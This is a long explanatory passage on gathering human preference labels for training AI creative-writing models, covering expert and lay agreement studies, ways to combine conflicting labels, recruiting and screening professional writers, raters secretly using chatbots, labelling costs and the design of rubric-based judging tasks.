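Psychologists who study creativity faced this problem long before language models, and in 1982 Teresa Amabile published a method for handling it, the consensual assessment technique. She defined a work as creative if suitable judges independently agree that it is. The researcher sets everyone the same task, such as writing a short poem, and recruits judges with experience in that field. Each judge works alone, without training or set criteria, and rates all the poems relative to one another rather than against an absolute standard. If the judges' ratings agree well enough, the researcher averages them to give each poem a creativity score.

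Researchers usually measure that agreement with coefficient alpha, which estimates how closely the panel's average ratings would match those of another panel of the same size and kind. An alpha of 1 means a perfect match. Alpha rises as the panel grows, because individual raters' quirks cancel out. According to Kaufman, Baer and Cole's *Expertise, Domains, and the Consensual Assessment Technique* (2009), expert panels generally reach between 0.80 and 0.90.

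Preference labelling shares much of this method, since raters work alone and compare texts. The main differences are that a pair usually gets one label instead of ten, and that developers have rarely asked who counts as a suitable judge. The technique does not determine who is suitable either. Kaufman and Baer admit that a crowd of non-experts might agree that *Twilight* was the best film of the millennium, and they rely on the judges' expertise to make the agreement meaningful, which means deciding whose opinion counts. Under the technique's definition, novices who disagree with experts are wrong about creativity, but they may still be right about what they enjoy.

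### Experts and novices on poems and stories

To see whether cheaper judges could replace experts, Kaufman and colleagues gave 205 college students ten minutes to write a "SciFaiku", a haiku about science fiction. Ten published poets and 106 other students then rated the poems for creativity from 1 to 6. For the 2009 study, Kaufman and colleagues had 205 students write a story in ten minutes under the title "2305" or "Execution". The ten experts were published writers, five with MFAs and three with doctorates in English. Kaufman and Baer bring the two sets of results together:

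| | Poems | Short stories |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between experts' and novices' average ratings | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| Alpha for ten experts | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Alpha for ten novices | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Alpha for the full novice panel | 0.94 | 0.93 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the two groups' average ratings rose and fell together perfectly. Both full panels were reliable, so random error explains little of the shortfall. The standard correction for unreliability raises the correlations only to roughly 0.25 for poems and 0.77 for stories. The students therefore had a stable collective taste in poetry that was only weakly related to the poets' taste.

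The 0.71 correlation for stories is encouraging for anyone who wants to use lay raters, but it took more than 100 of them. Based on the published figures, the average rating from three lay raters would correlate with the experts' average at only about 0.37. A developer who buys one to three lay labels per pair would therefore get much weaker agreement with experts.

The researchers suggest that novices do better with fiction because they know it better than poetry. The form of the poem may also matter. Amabile found a correlation of 0.80 between poets and educated non-poets who rated cinquains, a five-line form. Kaufman and Baer discount her result because working poets rarely write cinquains, so it is unclear who the experts are. The same doubt applies to the correlation of 0.22, since few poets can have much practice with science-fiction haiku. In the poetry data, the novices' highest average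 rating is 6.88 on a scale that stopped at 6, perhaps because of the method used to fill in missing ratings. This makes the novices' higher average (4.47, against the poets' 3.09) hard to trust, though it probably affects the correlation less.

Raters with intermediate expertise have agreed closely with experts. In an earlier comparison that Kaufman and Baer describe, talented high-school writers rated 27 stories and 28 poems, and their average ratings correlated with those of a mixed expert panel at 0.77 for the stories and 0.78 for the poems. Kaufman and colleagues also doubt that the most distinguished judges are always the best, and suggest that teachers who read beginners' poems might judge that work better than prize-winning poets would. Similarly, the right expert for a language model's stories may be someone who reads a lot of competent but unremarkable fiction.

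### One model for each reader

Expert and novice are crude categories because two novelists can have very different tastes. In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) instead estimated what each annotator seemed to care about. They pooled five public datasets, with 1,471 stories by people and language models and 101 annotators.

The researchers first measured 17 features of every text. Some describe its sentences, including their average length, how much their length varies and how deeply their clauses nest. Others describe vocabulary, reading difficulty, rhetorical devices, the spread of themes, how similar neighbouring sentences are in meaning, and how positive the tone is and how much it changes. Another is the probability a language model assigns to the words, with higher probability taken as a rough sign of less originality.

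The method assumes that a reader's liking for a text is roughly a weighted sum of these features:

U(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₇x₁₇

Here x₁ to x₁₇ are the features of the text and w₁ to w₁₇ are the weights one reader gives them. To estimate a reader's priorities, the researchers added up the reader's scores for each text and rescaled the totals to a range of 0 to 1. They then took every pair of texts with different totals, subtracted one text's features from the other's, and noted which text the reader had preferred. A student who rated 13 stories would supply up to 78 pairs.

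For each reader, the researchers trained a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the preferred text from these differences. It predicted choices better than a simpler linear model, which suggests that features affect a reader's choice in combination. The researchers then calculated how much each feature helped the trees separate preferred texts from rejected ones. The 17 resulting scores formed the reader's profile, and a clustering algorithm sorted the profiles into two groups without information about the readers' backgrounds.

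| Texts | Number | Readers | Cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film synopses of about 80 words | 122 | 68 business students | Mostly surface-focused |
| Stories from short prompts | 1,056 | 10 Mechanical Turk workers | Mostly surface-focused |
| Comic stories in one novelist's style | 65 | 10 creative writing students | Mixed |
| *New Yorker* stories and AI stories with the same plots | 48 | 7 critics and writers | Mostly holistic |
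| Film synopses of about 600 words | 180 | 6 literary critics | Mostly holistic |

Sentence length, clause structure, vocabulary and reading difficulty best predicted the preferences of the readers whom Marco and colleagues call surface-focused. For the holistic readers, the best predictors were the spread of themes, sentence rhythm, the variety of rhetorical devices and the handling of tone. Among the longer synopses, for example, the critics preferred the novelist Patricio Pron's to GPT-4's. Pron's were much less cheerful, with an average tone of 0.05 against 0.78, and their neighbouring sentences were less alike.

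The AI synopses that the business students tended to prefer had easier vocabulary than the human ones, but longer sentences (28 words against 25) and more complex grammar, so the surface-focused readers did not simply want short, plain sentences. This part of the evidence is shaky. A feature's importance shows only that it helped predict choices, not whether readers liked it, so the researchers inferred readers' preferences from the average features of the texts that each group favoured. Their vocabulary measure also gives large negative values for the short synopses, which its formula should not allow.

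The clusters match expertise well at the extremes, and the creative writing students are split between the clusters, as people partway through their training might be. But the datasets differ in their texts as well as their readers, so expertise may not be what separates the clusters. An 80-word synopsis leaves little room for themes to develop. Tone also separated Pron's synopses from GPT-4's so well that anyone who preferred Pron's, for any reason, would get a profile in which tone looked important.

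The same problem affects the share of comparisons that AI texts won, which was 57.6% with the business students, 23.0% with the creative writing students, 13.1% with Pron's critics and 2.2% with the *New Yorker* panel. The human texts they were compared with also varied widely, from synopses on public film databases to stories in a famous magazine. The comparison of trained writers and lay judges on identical pairs is better evidence that the readers themselves differ. Marco and colleagues add a way to describe the difference and warn that people with similar training can have different priorities.

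### When the experts disagree

The mixed group in that study came from Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams, who asked 12 language models and five creative writing students to write about an epic fight between a pterodactyl and Ignatius J. Reilly, the hero of John Kennedy Toole's comic novel *A Confederacy of Dunces*. Two of ten creative writing students marked each of the 65 stories on ten criteria, from readability to dark humour. The markers' weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.48, and their overall scores had a correlation of 0.58.

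That is moderate agreement, and the wide range of quality among the stories probably raised it. GPT-4's stories averaged 80 out of 100, while those of Alpaca, a small open model, averaged 32. One of the AI stories was only 23 words long. Two markers can easily agree that a fragment is bad, but preference pairs from current models are seldom that easy to judge.

Trained readers did not automatically favour human writers. They gave the student writers an average of 70, ten points below GPT-4, although the students scored highest for originality. With only ten marks per source, the difference in overall scores was not statistically significant.

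Experts may also disagree with themselves. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026), nine experts in language technology and IT scored business proposals on qualities such as technical validity and innovativeness, then scored some of them again about three months later. Of the repeated scores, 37.5% were the same, 37.5% were a point higher and 25% were a point lower. The researchers do not report how many scores they compared, and those percentages would fit a sample as small as eight. Choices between two texts may be steadier, because an expert who starts scoring everything a point higher will still prefer the same text.

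Lin and colleagues also tried to make a language model reproduce each expert's scores. Before adaptation, the model's scores exactly matched one expert's 34% of the time and another's only 2% of the time. Adding the experts' own written criteria usually made the imitation worse. Across the experts, the adapted model matched 36% of the scores for technical validity but only 4% of those for innovativeness. The study used business proposals, which are very different from fiction, and it did not directly measure agreement between experts. Still, of the qualities scored, innovativeness is the closest to originality in a story, so a developer should not expect a few expert labels to teach a model what original writing is.

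### Whether writing degrees teach a house style

Experts may also agree too much because they were trained alike. Critics of American MFA workshops often complain that graduates all learn to favour concrete detail over explanation, restraint over open feeling, and endings that leave something unsaid. If most of a project's raters have this training, they may reward these habits as if they were quality. Training against the resulting reward model would then replace one uniform style with another.

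Expert judges may agree partly because they were taught the same style, and the research on them does little to rule this out. Kaufman and colleagues recruited their ten poets through a website for alumni of a single poetry workshop, so some of the poets' agreement may reflect what that workshop taught. Written marking schemes can also pass on a style. Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams used a scheme that comes partly from a textbook Williams co-wrote. He teaches in Australia, so the problem would not be uniquely American.

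People without workshop training often reach similar verdicts, which is the best reply to the objection that writers judge by a private workshop code. In another comparison that Kaufman and Baer report, psychologists who study creativity rated the same 28 poems as a panel of creative writers, and the two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.87. Schoolteachers' ratings correlated with the writers' at 0.73. For stories, the correlations with the writers were 0.67 for the psychologists and 0.69 for the teachers. Pron's critics, who included scholars and editors of Spanish-language work, also fell mostly into the same cluster as the *New Yorker* panel, although both groups were comparing accomplished authors with AI.

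Despite these correlations, the writers may still favour a house style, especially in stories, where slightly more than half of the variation in the psychologists' or teachers' ratings was unrelated to the writers' ratings. A project can test for this by giving some of its pairs to genre novelists, translators or editors from other countries. If they reverse the MFA graduates' choices mainly when one text is restrained and the other is ornate or openly emotional, the labels reflect the taste of one school of writing.

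### Three ways to combine conflicting labels

Even carefully chosen raters will disagree on some pairs, and how their labels are combined can determine which story wins. With the two lighthouse stories, for example, nine lay readers might prefer A, the one with the rescue, by six to three, while four trained writers prefer B, the one with the logbook, by three to one.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
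| Majority label | A preferred, by 7 votes to 6 |
| Separate scores for each group | A leads by 0.69 for lay readers, B leads by 1.10 for writers |
| A model of each rater | A for some users and B for others, depending on their past choices |

A majority label is easy to produce and gives the developer one ordinary preference pair, but the label is the same whether the vote was seven to six or thirteen to none. Two more writers who preferred the losing text would have reversed the seven-to-six result, so that label depends on the mix of people the developer happened to hire. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work finding that majority voting can erase important differences between annotators.

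With separate scores, the developer trains one reward model on the lay labels and another on the writers'. The leads in the table come from the Bradley–Terry formula, which converts the lay raters' two-to-one preference for A into a lead of 0.69 and the writers' three-to-one preference for B into a lead of 1.10. If the developer averages the two scores equally, B wins by 0.20. A wins only if the lay score gets more than about 61% of the weight. The developer therefore has to choose the weight openly, whereas under a majority vote the mix of raters hired would have set it implicitly. Equal weights are not quite neutral, because a group whose members agree more produces larger leads and so has more influence.

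Group scores still leave out the preferences of the three lay readers who chose B and the writer who chose A, but a model of each rater includes them. Suppose A scores 3 for clarity and 1 for what it leaves unsaid, while B scores 1 and 3. A reader who gives clarity a weight of 0.6 and what is left unsaid a weight of 0.3 will value A at 2.1 and B at 1.5. A reader with those weights swapped will value A at 1.5 and B at 2.1. Once the model has estimated a reader's weights, it can predict that reader's choice between stories nobody has labelled.

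This suits a project that wants to serve individual users, but it needs many labels from every rater and some way to match new users to raters. When Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a model on only a few examples from each expert, it reproduced at most 46% of an expert's scores exactly.

For most fiction projects, separate group scores look like the best compromise. They need only a note of each rater's background, and they show the developer where lay readers and writers disagree. A developer who is unsure can store every individual label with the rater's identity and choose a method later. Storing only the majority label would rule this out, because the individual votes can't be recovered from it.

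## Recruiting and screening professional writers

A developer that wants trained writers among its raters has to find and test them, then keep them long enough to label thousands of pairs. AI companies and their suppliers have advertised for such writers since at least 2023. Their job listings are fairly clear about who counts as an expert but much vaguer about what the experts do.

### From degrees to book sales

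In May 2023 Scale AI, which had supplied some of the raters for InstructGPT, sought creative writers through *AI Training for Creative Writers (English, Japanese & Hindi)*. It offered $25 to $50 an hour to people who had written professionally and held a master's degree or doctorate in any subject. That September, Quartz reported that the Australian firm Appen also wanted writers with advanced degrees, and that the job site Remotasks was hiring creative writers in languages such as Xhosa and Slovenian. Remotasks set its pay by language, at $15.50 an hour for Catalan and as little as $3.24 for Turkish.

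Techdirt's *Silicon Valley Starts Hiring Poets To Fix Shitty Writing By Undercooked "AI"* (2023) quotes the news site Rest of World, which had found listings for poets, novelists and playwrights alongside dozens for general annotators with humanities degrees. The distinction between experts and well-read generalists was already not strict. In another listing, Scale AI offered $25.22 an hour and made professional writing experience optional.

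Scale AI later recruited journalists through its platform Outlier. Those interviewed in Nieman Lab's *Meet the journalists training AI models for Meta and OpenAI* (2025) spent much of their time checking facts. One worked mostly in 30-minute blocks, rating chatbot answers against a rubric for $17 to $20 an hour, while another earned about $35 an hour. A Scale AI spokesperson said journalists made "great general contributors", so the company was largely using trained writers as skilled generalists.

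In January 2026, a listing for a *Writing Specialist* at xAI, then the developer of the chatbot Grok, required novelists and short-story writers to prove at least two of five achievements: a deal with a major publishing house, sales of more than 50,000 copies, ten or more stories in major magazines, recognition from a major award, or critical acclaim such as a starred review. The job paid $40 to $125 an hour. A later copy of the listing adds separate rules for screenwriters, who could qualify with two produced feature films or ten broadcast episodes.

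Mercor, a start-up that recruits professionals for AI laboratories, seeks similar qualifications in novelists, journalists and essayists. In its *Writing Expert* listing, it asks for ten years' experience, substantial published work, appearances in prestigious publications, and awards or fellowships. Mercor calls these "ideal qualifications", so they leave room for exceptions, unlike xAI's. The pay is $75 to $100 an hour, although another version of the listing goes up to $150 and adds playwrights and social media managers.

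Requirements have not risen steadily. In its job listing *AI Tutor, Writing*, SpaceXSI, which now develops Grok, requires five years of professional writing or an equivalent record. Novel deals and awards are advantages but not required. The company's top pay rate is 40% below xAI's.

| Listing | Hourly pay | Main requirement for fiction writers |
|---|---|---|
| Scale AI, 2023 | $25–50 | Master's or doctorate, and professional writing |
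| xAI, January 2026 | $40–125 | Two of five proofs of success |
| Mercor, two versions | $75–100 or $75–150 | Ideally ten years, publications and awards |
| SpaceXSI | $35–75 | Five years of professional writing, or equivalent |

### Four kinds of work under one job title

Scale AI's 2023 listing included ranking a model's answers and writing a short story as separate examples of projects. The newer listings combine such tasks in one role. xAI's specialists "evaluate, refine, and create" writing, and Mercor's specialists review and refine AI text, judge its literary quality and give editorial feedback. But writing, editing, ranking and setting criteria train a model in different ways, and someone who is good at one may be poor at another.

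A writer who produces a story for a prompt gives the language model a text to imitate directly, without a reward model, so the writer's opinion of other people's stories hardly matters. A writer who edits a model's story leaves two versions, which a developer can turn into a preference pair by labelling the revision as better. Such pairs are cheap to collect, but they mainly teach a reward model to distinguish a draft from its corrected version. They can't teach it to choose between two different stories written for the same prompt. Ranking produces pairs of that kind, and it requires careful reading but no writing.

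Writing grading criteria is the most recent of these jobs to become common. For The Verge, Josh Dzieza interviewed dozens of people who produce training data for AI companies, and the Chinese news site 凤凰网 published a translation as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). The article describes several hundred people who wrote questions a user might ask a chatbot, then an ideal answer to each, then a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours. AI companies pay for these lists because another model can use them to check work that has no automatic test, though a dull story can still satisfy every item.

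The companies have not made public how they divide their writers' time among these tasks. Job postings usually leave out the AI developer's name, and workers have to sign non-disclosure agreements, according to the CBS News article *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*. Listings from xAI and SpaceXSI name the companies' own product, but, like Mercor's, they omit how many writers are hired, how many judge each text, how often the writers agree and whether their choices train a reward model. The InstructGPT paper, by contrast, gave the number of raters, the screening test and the rate of agreement.

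### What the credentials select for

Each of xAI's five proofs shows that some group approved of a novelist's own work, so the choice of proof partly determines whose taste the panel will share. None of them tests whether the novelist can judge someone else's story. The table gives the likely effect of each proof.

| Proof | Whose approval it records | Who would usually fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Deal with a major publishing house | Editors who expect a book to sell | Small-press and self-published novelists |
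| More than 50,000 copies sold | Paying readers | Most experimental novelists |
| Ten stories in major magazines | Magazine editors | Writers who only write novels |
| Recognition from a major award | Juries | Popular writers whom juries ignore |
| Starred reviews or press features | Professional reviewers | Writers whom the trade press doesn't cover |

Because applicants must meet two of the five criteria, a literary novelist with a major publisher, one starred review and very low sales would qualify, but a self-published romance writer with a million sales and no reviews or prizes would not. The romance writer may know more about what ordinary readers enjoy, so a developer that wants to record popular taste should probably accept high sales alone as a qualification.

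xAI does not mention an MFA in its fiction rules, but almost all the experts in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's comparison had one or were studying for one. So the best evidence that expert and lay judgement differ comes from people xAI might well have rejected. Commercially successful novelists may judge as those experts did, or they may agree with lay readers more often.

Poets had to meet stricter conditions: an advanced degree, publications showing mastery of traditional forms "from haiku to sonnet to villanelle", a history of awards or residencies, and at least one more major distinction. xAI told poets who mainly publish free verse, which has no regular metre or rhyme, not to apply. This excluded most people who judge contemporary English-language poetry for a living, because free verse is its usual form. Techdirt mentions a study in which a language model failed to imitate Walt Whitman,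 the best-known early master of free verse in English, even after seeing 17 poems. xAI's rule would have turned away the poets best placed to explain that failure. One argument for the rule is that a poet trained in fixed forms can spot a broken sonnet, which is a fairly objective fault. SpaceXSI has dropped the ban and now prefers publications that show "formal range".

Verification also excludes people. xAI rejected any claim it could not check through a web address, an ISBN or an awards site, and barred applicants from reapplying if they made claims covered by a confidentiality agreement. These rules keep out frauds, but also ghostwriters, whose contracts often forbid them to name their books. Mercor says it may consider memoir ghostwriters, along with editors, literary agents, manuscript readers and critics. Most of these people regularly choose among other writers' texts, so their work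 is closer to preference labelling than a novelist's is.

Mercor's applicants also face an automated interview. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* reports that interviews on such platforms assess speech as well as answers, counting each "um" and measuring words per minute. A writer who thinks slowly and speaks haltingly might do badly, though such a writer is not obviously a worse judge of prose.

### What the workers report

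Robin Palmer, a Hollywood screenwriter and author, told CBS News that she spends 30 hours a week teaching chatbots creative writing through Mercor. She compares the models to beginners handing in work, and judges their writing on its structure, characterisation and transitions. She enjoys seeing the models improve, but accepts that some colleagues might liken the job to crossing a picket line.

Her questions suit a model that makes beginners' mistakes. They are less useful for choosing between two structurally sound stories that differ only in how interesting they are.

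Katya, a former journalist whose story opens Dzieza's article, also liked the work, which felt to her like a real job. She had been on a Mercor project for two days when it stopped, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was cancelled. Mercor then offered her a job rating conversations, many apparently between a chatbot and people practising English. The induction meeting was on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she was to sign the contract. She accepted and worked until she had to sleep. A screenwriter in the same article, as quoted by Longreads, called the system "the gig economy to the very extreme".

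Another worker, a communications specialist, told Bianet that her client had sharply cut the time allowed for each task, withheld pay for tasks that ran over, and tripled the number of people on the project. Futurism reports that Mercor dismissed thousands of data labellers in 2025, then hired them back for a similar project. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* includes interviews with a Canadian journalist whose contract with xAI ended after six months, and an Indian journalist who was paid by the task and found the competition for assignments exhausting. The Canadian, however, earned more than she had in journalism.

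Only a handful of workers gave these accounts, and several of them did not work on fiction. Workers with a grievance may also be more willing to talk to reporters. The accounts show that such conditions exist on these platforms, but not how common they are on creative writing projects.

### How working conditions could affect the labels

No study cited here measures how such conditions change professional writers' judgements of fiction, so what follows is inference.

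The time limits are the most worrying because a writer who loses pay after a fixed number of minutes has a reason to skim, and skimming probably favours the easier text. A developer could then hire a prize-winning novelist and get judgments close to those of a hurried lay reader.

A project that ends its writers' work abruptly loses the practice they have gained. The teachers in Karpinska and colleagues' study needed practice before they used the rating scale consistently, and a project that keeps replacing its writers has to repeat that adjustment with each new group. Choosing between two texts may need less practice than scoring them. But if the client changes the panel halfway through, the second half of the dataset may also reflect different tastes, and the reward model will average the two halves without any sign that they differ.

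Low pay and unpaid applications affect who takes part. SpaceXSI asks for two writing samples and Mercor for a writing interview, and neither listing mentions payment for this stage. Katya closed the page when she first saw the automated interview and returned only after several more weeks without work, whereas a novelist with a steady income may never return. If rates fall, the people with the best alternatives will probably leave first, although that does not make those who stay worse judges.

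Many writers refuse the work on principle. One radio reporter, interviewed by Nieman Lab, publicly mocked Outlier's offer as pay for helping to make her own job obsolete. Expert panels will therefore include few of the people who most dislike AI writing. That might make the panels fairer to machine prose, or less sensitive to habits the absent writers would have noticed.

### A screening procedure

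A developer can avoid much of this by testing for judgement directly. Verified publications are a sensible first check because they are hard to fake and quick to confirm. For ghostwriters and editors, a publisher's reference can replace a public credit. Setting quotas at this stage for genre novelists, literary novelists, editors and translators also helps keep one school of writing from supplying the whole panel.

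Each candidate then judges a paid trial batch of, say, 40 pairs that a varied reference panel has already judged. If the pass mark is agreement with the panel's majority on at least 26 pairs (65%), someone choosing at random would pass about 4% of the time, while a writer who agrees with the panel on 70% of pairs in the long run would pass about 81% of the time. Shortening the trial to 20 pairs isn't worth the savings, because 13% of random guessers would pass at the same 65% mark.

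The pass mark for agreement with the reference panel should stay low. OpenAI's screening for InstructGPT favoured candidates who ranked answers as the researchers did, and a high pass mark here would favour candidates who rank writing as the panel does. Agreement can show that a candidate is paying attention, but a candidate who agrees with the panel 90% of the time is not necessarily a better judge than one who agrees 70% of the time.

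Written reasons can show more about a candidate than the choices alone. For each choice, the candidate writes two or three sentences and quotes the passage that decided it. An editor who doesn't know the candidate's credentials then checks whether the quoted words have the claimed effect and whether that effect would justify the choice. The editor should pass a well-supported choice even when the panel chose differently. This test favours people who have learned to talk about prose, as most workshop graduates have, so a candidate with clumsy explanations but consistent choices deserves a second look.

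To check consistency, the developer shows ten of the pairs again at least a week later, with the two texts in the opposite order. Someone guessing at random would repeat at least eight of the ten choices only about 5% of the time, while a writer who is 90% consistent would do so 93% of the time. Swapping the order also exposes anyone who always picks the text on the left, because all their choices will flip. But a rater who always picks the longer story would repeat all ten choices, so passing doesn't prove that a writer has good taste.

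The main project should keep using the same repeats and a few reference pairs, since writers who were careful in the test may hurry once they have the job.

### Raters who let a chatbot decide

Crowdworkers were using chatbots to do writing tasks within months of ChatGPT's release. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) repeated an earlier experiment in which Mechanical Turk workers summarised the abstracts of research papers. They recorded keystrokes and trained a classifier to recognise machine-written summaries, and used both to estimate that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. They note that summarising is unusually well suited to chatbots, so the rate may not apply to other tasks.

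Well-paid experts also use AI to critique AI, though it is unclear how often. A Mercor spokesperson said the company had caught some contractors doing this, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*. Mercor requires contractors to install time-tracking software, partly to prevent this, and asks a small percentage of applicants to share their screens during the interview.

A rater who only has to click on the better story gains little from a chatbot, because clicking at random is even quicker. Requiring written reasons, the most useful part of the screening, makes a chatbot more tempting and so may encourage the cheating it is meant to expose. A rater could choose honestly and use a chatbot only to phrase the explanation, which does little harm to the label, or could paste in both stories and submit the chatbot's choice.

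Consulting a chatbot could do more damage than random clicking, because raters who use the same chatbot will make the same mistakes. Suppose 70% of trained writers would choose the logbook story and the chatbot always chooses the rescue. If a third of the judgements come from the chatbot, the logbook's share falls from 70% to 47%, and a majority of three judges would choose it about 45% of the time instead of 78%. Measuring agreement may not expose the problem, since raters who all relied on the chatbot would agree perfectly.

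A developer can block pasting, record keystrokes with the writers' consent and run the writers' stated reasons through a program that detects machine-written text. None of this stops someone from retyping an answer from a phone. A better check is to have several current chatbots judge every pair in advance, then briefly call any rater who agrees with them much more often than the other writers do, especially on pairs where writers and chatbots usually differ. On the call, the developer and the rater can talk through a few recent decisions. This matters because some honest writers will share a chatbot's taste, and dismissing them on statistics alone would remove a real preference from the data.

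### What the labels cost

The experts in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's study earned $75 for ten quality comparisons, or $7.50 per judgement. With three judges per pair, each label costs $22.50. At that rate, labelling one public training set of 43,827 story comparisons would cost about $986,000.

That budget covers 131,481 judgements. At ten judgements an hour, 20 writers working Palmer's 30 hours a week would need about 22 weeks. That pace is optimistic because it leaves six minutes per pair to read both passages and explain the choice. If each pair took ten minutes, $75 for ten pairs would come to $45 an hour, well below Mercor's minimum for writers.

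The table compares this with other arrangements. The generalist rate is the $50 an hour that CBS News gives for Mercor's general annotators.

| Arrangement | Cost per judgement | Judges per pair | Cost of 43,827 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers, $75 for ten pairs | $7.50 | 3 | $986,000 |
| The same, with a third judge only to break ties | $7.50 | 2.3 on average | $756,000 |
| Writers at $75 an hour, ten minutes a pair | $12.50 | 3 | $1,644,000 |
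| Generalists at $50 an hour, ten minutes a pair | $8.33 | 3 | $1,096,000 |

The tie-breaking row assumes that the first two writers agree on 70% of pairs. When they agree, a third vote can't change the majority, so skipping it gives the developer the same labels for 23% less. But without that vote, the developer can't tell a unanimous choice from a two-to-one choice, which it would need to do to estimate how strong the writers' preferences are.

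At these rates, writers cost 50% more than generalists. The gap would be far wider if generalists earned the $17 to $20 an hour that one journalist earned on Outlier. Story length could affect cost more than expertise does. If each story ran to 2,000 words and a comparison took 20 minutes, writers at $75 an hour would cost $75 per label and almost $3.3 million in total. These figures exclude the recruiting company's fee, which is not in the listings.

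Screening is a small part of the cost. Fifty trial judgements, including the ten repeats, cost $375 per candidate at the study's rate, so testing 60 candidates to find 20 raters would cost $22,500, about 2% of the $986,000. Each rater who passes will then make more than 6,500 judgements.

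## Designing the judging task

A writer who passes the screening may make thousands of judgements, so the developer has to decide carefully what each one involves. Given the two lighthouse stories, the writer could pick the better one, pick one and explain why, score each against a list of criteria, or rewrite the weak passages in one of them. A developer can turn any of these into preference pairs, but a reward model will learn different things from each.

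| Form of judgement | What it records | Cost | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare choice | Which text the rater prefers overall | Reading time and a click | The reason, and whether either text was any good |
| Choice with reasons | The choice and whatever the rater can say about it | $7.50 for two short passages | Some preferences that are hard to explain |
| Rubric | Separate answers about one text at a time | $20 for a story of about 1,400 words | Qualities missing from the list, and how qualities combine |
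| Edit | Where a text is weak, and a better version | $4 for a paragraph of about 200 words | Differences in plot, viewpoint and structure |

The costs are what researchers paid experts in three studies. The texts differed in length, so the figures are only a rough guide.

### A choice with no explanation

Picking a favorite without giving reasons is quick and doesn't require a theory of good writing. A rater who finds a story haunting but can't say why can still choose it.

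A preference label doesn't show what the rater was responding to. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) point out in *Can AI writing be salvaged?* that two answers to the same prompt may differ in many ways, and that both may be bad. Raters usually have to pick one anyway. If both stories open with the same stock sunset, the label doesn't teach the reward model whether that opening is good or bad.

Collecting more pairs may not reveal what raters were responding to. If smooth prose and tidy endings usually occur in the same stories, a reward model can't easily separate a preference for one from a preference for the other.

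Ranking several texts at once, as the InstructGPT raters did, produces more comparison pairs from the same amount of reading. But when Chakrabarty and colleagues asked writers to rank four versions of a paragraph, the writers struggled to separate their second choice from their third, so the researchers cut the number of versions to three.

### Asking for reasons

Written reasons are useful for screening raters, and they may also help in training. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) reports that adding reasons to a reward model's training examples raised its accuracy on a test of writing judgements from 57.6% to 70.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote those reasons, imitating a handful of examples by two professional writers, so experts may not need to write all the reasons used in training.

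Experts also need time to write their explanations. At 25 words a minute, the average explanation from the trained writers in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's comparison would take about five minutes to write.

Asking raters to explain a choice may also change it. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites psychological research from 1977 for the view that people under observation tend to report the preferences they can put into words. A rater who can't explain the appeal of the logbook may switch to the rescue, whose neat structure is easy to praise.

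Recording the choice before asking for the reason removes some of this pressure. Raters who know they will be asked may still make safe choices, so it is better to ask for reasons after only a random sample of choices, without telling raters in advance which ones.

### Fourteen questions about a story

A rubric breaks the judgement into parts. Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023), in *Art or Artifice?*, built one from the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, which use tasks such as finding unusual uses for an object. Those tests score how many ideas a person has (fluency) and how varied (flexibility), unusual (originality) and detailed (elaboration) the ideas are. The researchers wanted to apply the same four headings to a finished story instead of a person's thinking.

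The researchers recruited eight experts, including creative writing teachers, MFA students, a young adult novelist and a screenwriter. Each spent 20 minutes proposing up to five measures under each heading, then read a *New Yorker* story and revised the list. This produced 126 measures, many of them near-duplicates. Three of the researchers sorted them into 14 groups and chose the best-worded measure from each. GPT-4 rewrote any chosen measure that wasn't already a question as one that a reader could answer yes or no. It also drafted a longer explanation of each question, which three experts checked and corrected.

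Ten new experts then applied the questions to 48 stories. Four taught creative writing at universities, two were literary agents and four were writers with MFAs. Twelve of the stories came from the *New Yorker*. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each wrote 12 of the others from one-sentence summaries of the *New Yorker* plots. The researchers prompted the models to expand their drafts until they were roughly as long as the originals. Three experts read each story without knowing its source, answered all 14 questions and gave a reason for every answer. The table shows how often the *New Yorker* stories passed and how far the experts agreed across all 48 stories.

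| Heading | Question, in brief | *New Yorker* pass rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Is the pacing appropriate? | 94.4% | 0.39 |
| Fluency | Do scenes and summary balance? | 91.7% | 0.27 |
| Fluency | Is the use of metaphor, idiom or allusion sophisticated? | 88.9% | 0.37 |
| Fluency | Does the ending feel earned? | 91.7% | 0.48 |
| Fluency | Do the parts form a satisfying whole? | 91.7% | 0.27 |
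| Flexibility | Are varied, even unlikeable, viewpoints convincing? | 72.2% | 0.44 |
| Flexibility | Do inner life and outward action balance? | 91.7% | 0.32 |
| Flexibility | Are the turns both surprising and fitting? | 88.9% | 0.39 |
| Originality | Would an average reader gain an original idea? | 75.0% | 0.66 |
| Originality | Is it free of clichés? | 91.7% | 0.40 |
| Originality | Is the form original? | 63.9% | 0.41 |
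| Elaboration | Is the world believable to the senses? | 94.4% | 0.33 |
| Elaboration | Are the characters as complex as they need to be? | 61.1% | 0.31 |
| Elaboration | Is there meaning beneath the surface? | 88.9% | 0.66 |

The average kappa was 0.41, which is moderate agreement. The experts' counts of how many questions each story passed had a correlation of 0.69, so the researchers recommend using all 14 questions together and comparing totals.

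The 0.69 probably overstates how well the rubric would work on preference pairs. *New Yorker* stories passed about 12 questions on average, while the AI stories passed between one and four. Any two readers who could tell these groups apart would produce similar totals. Experts agreed most on the questions about original ideas and hidden meaning, which the AI stories almost always failed. Two stories by current models would differ much less, and the study doesn't report how well experts agreed on the AI stories alone.

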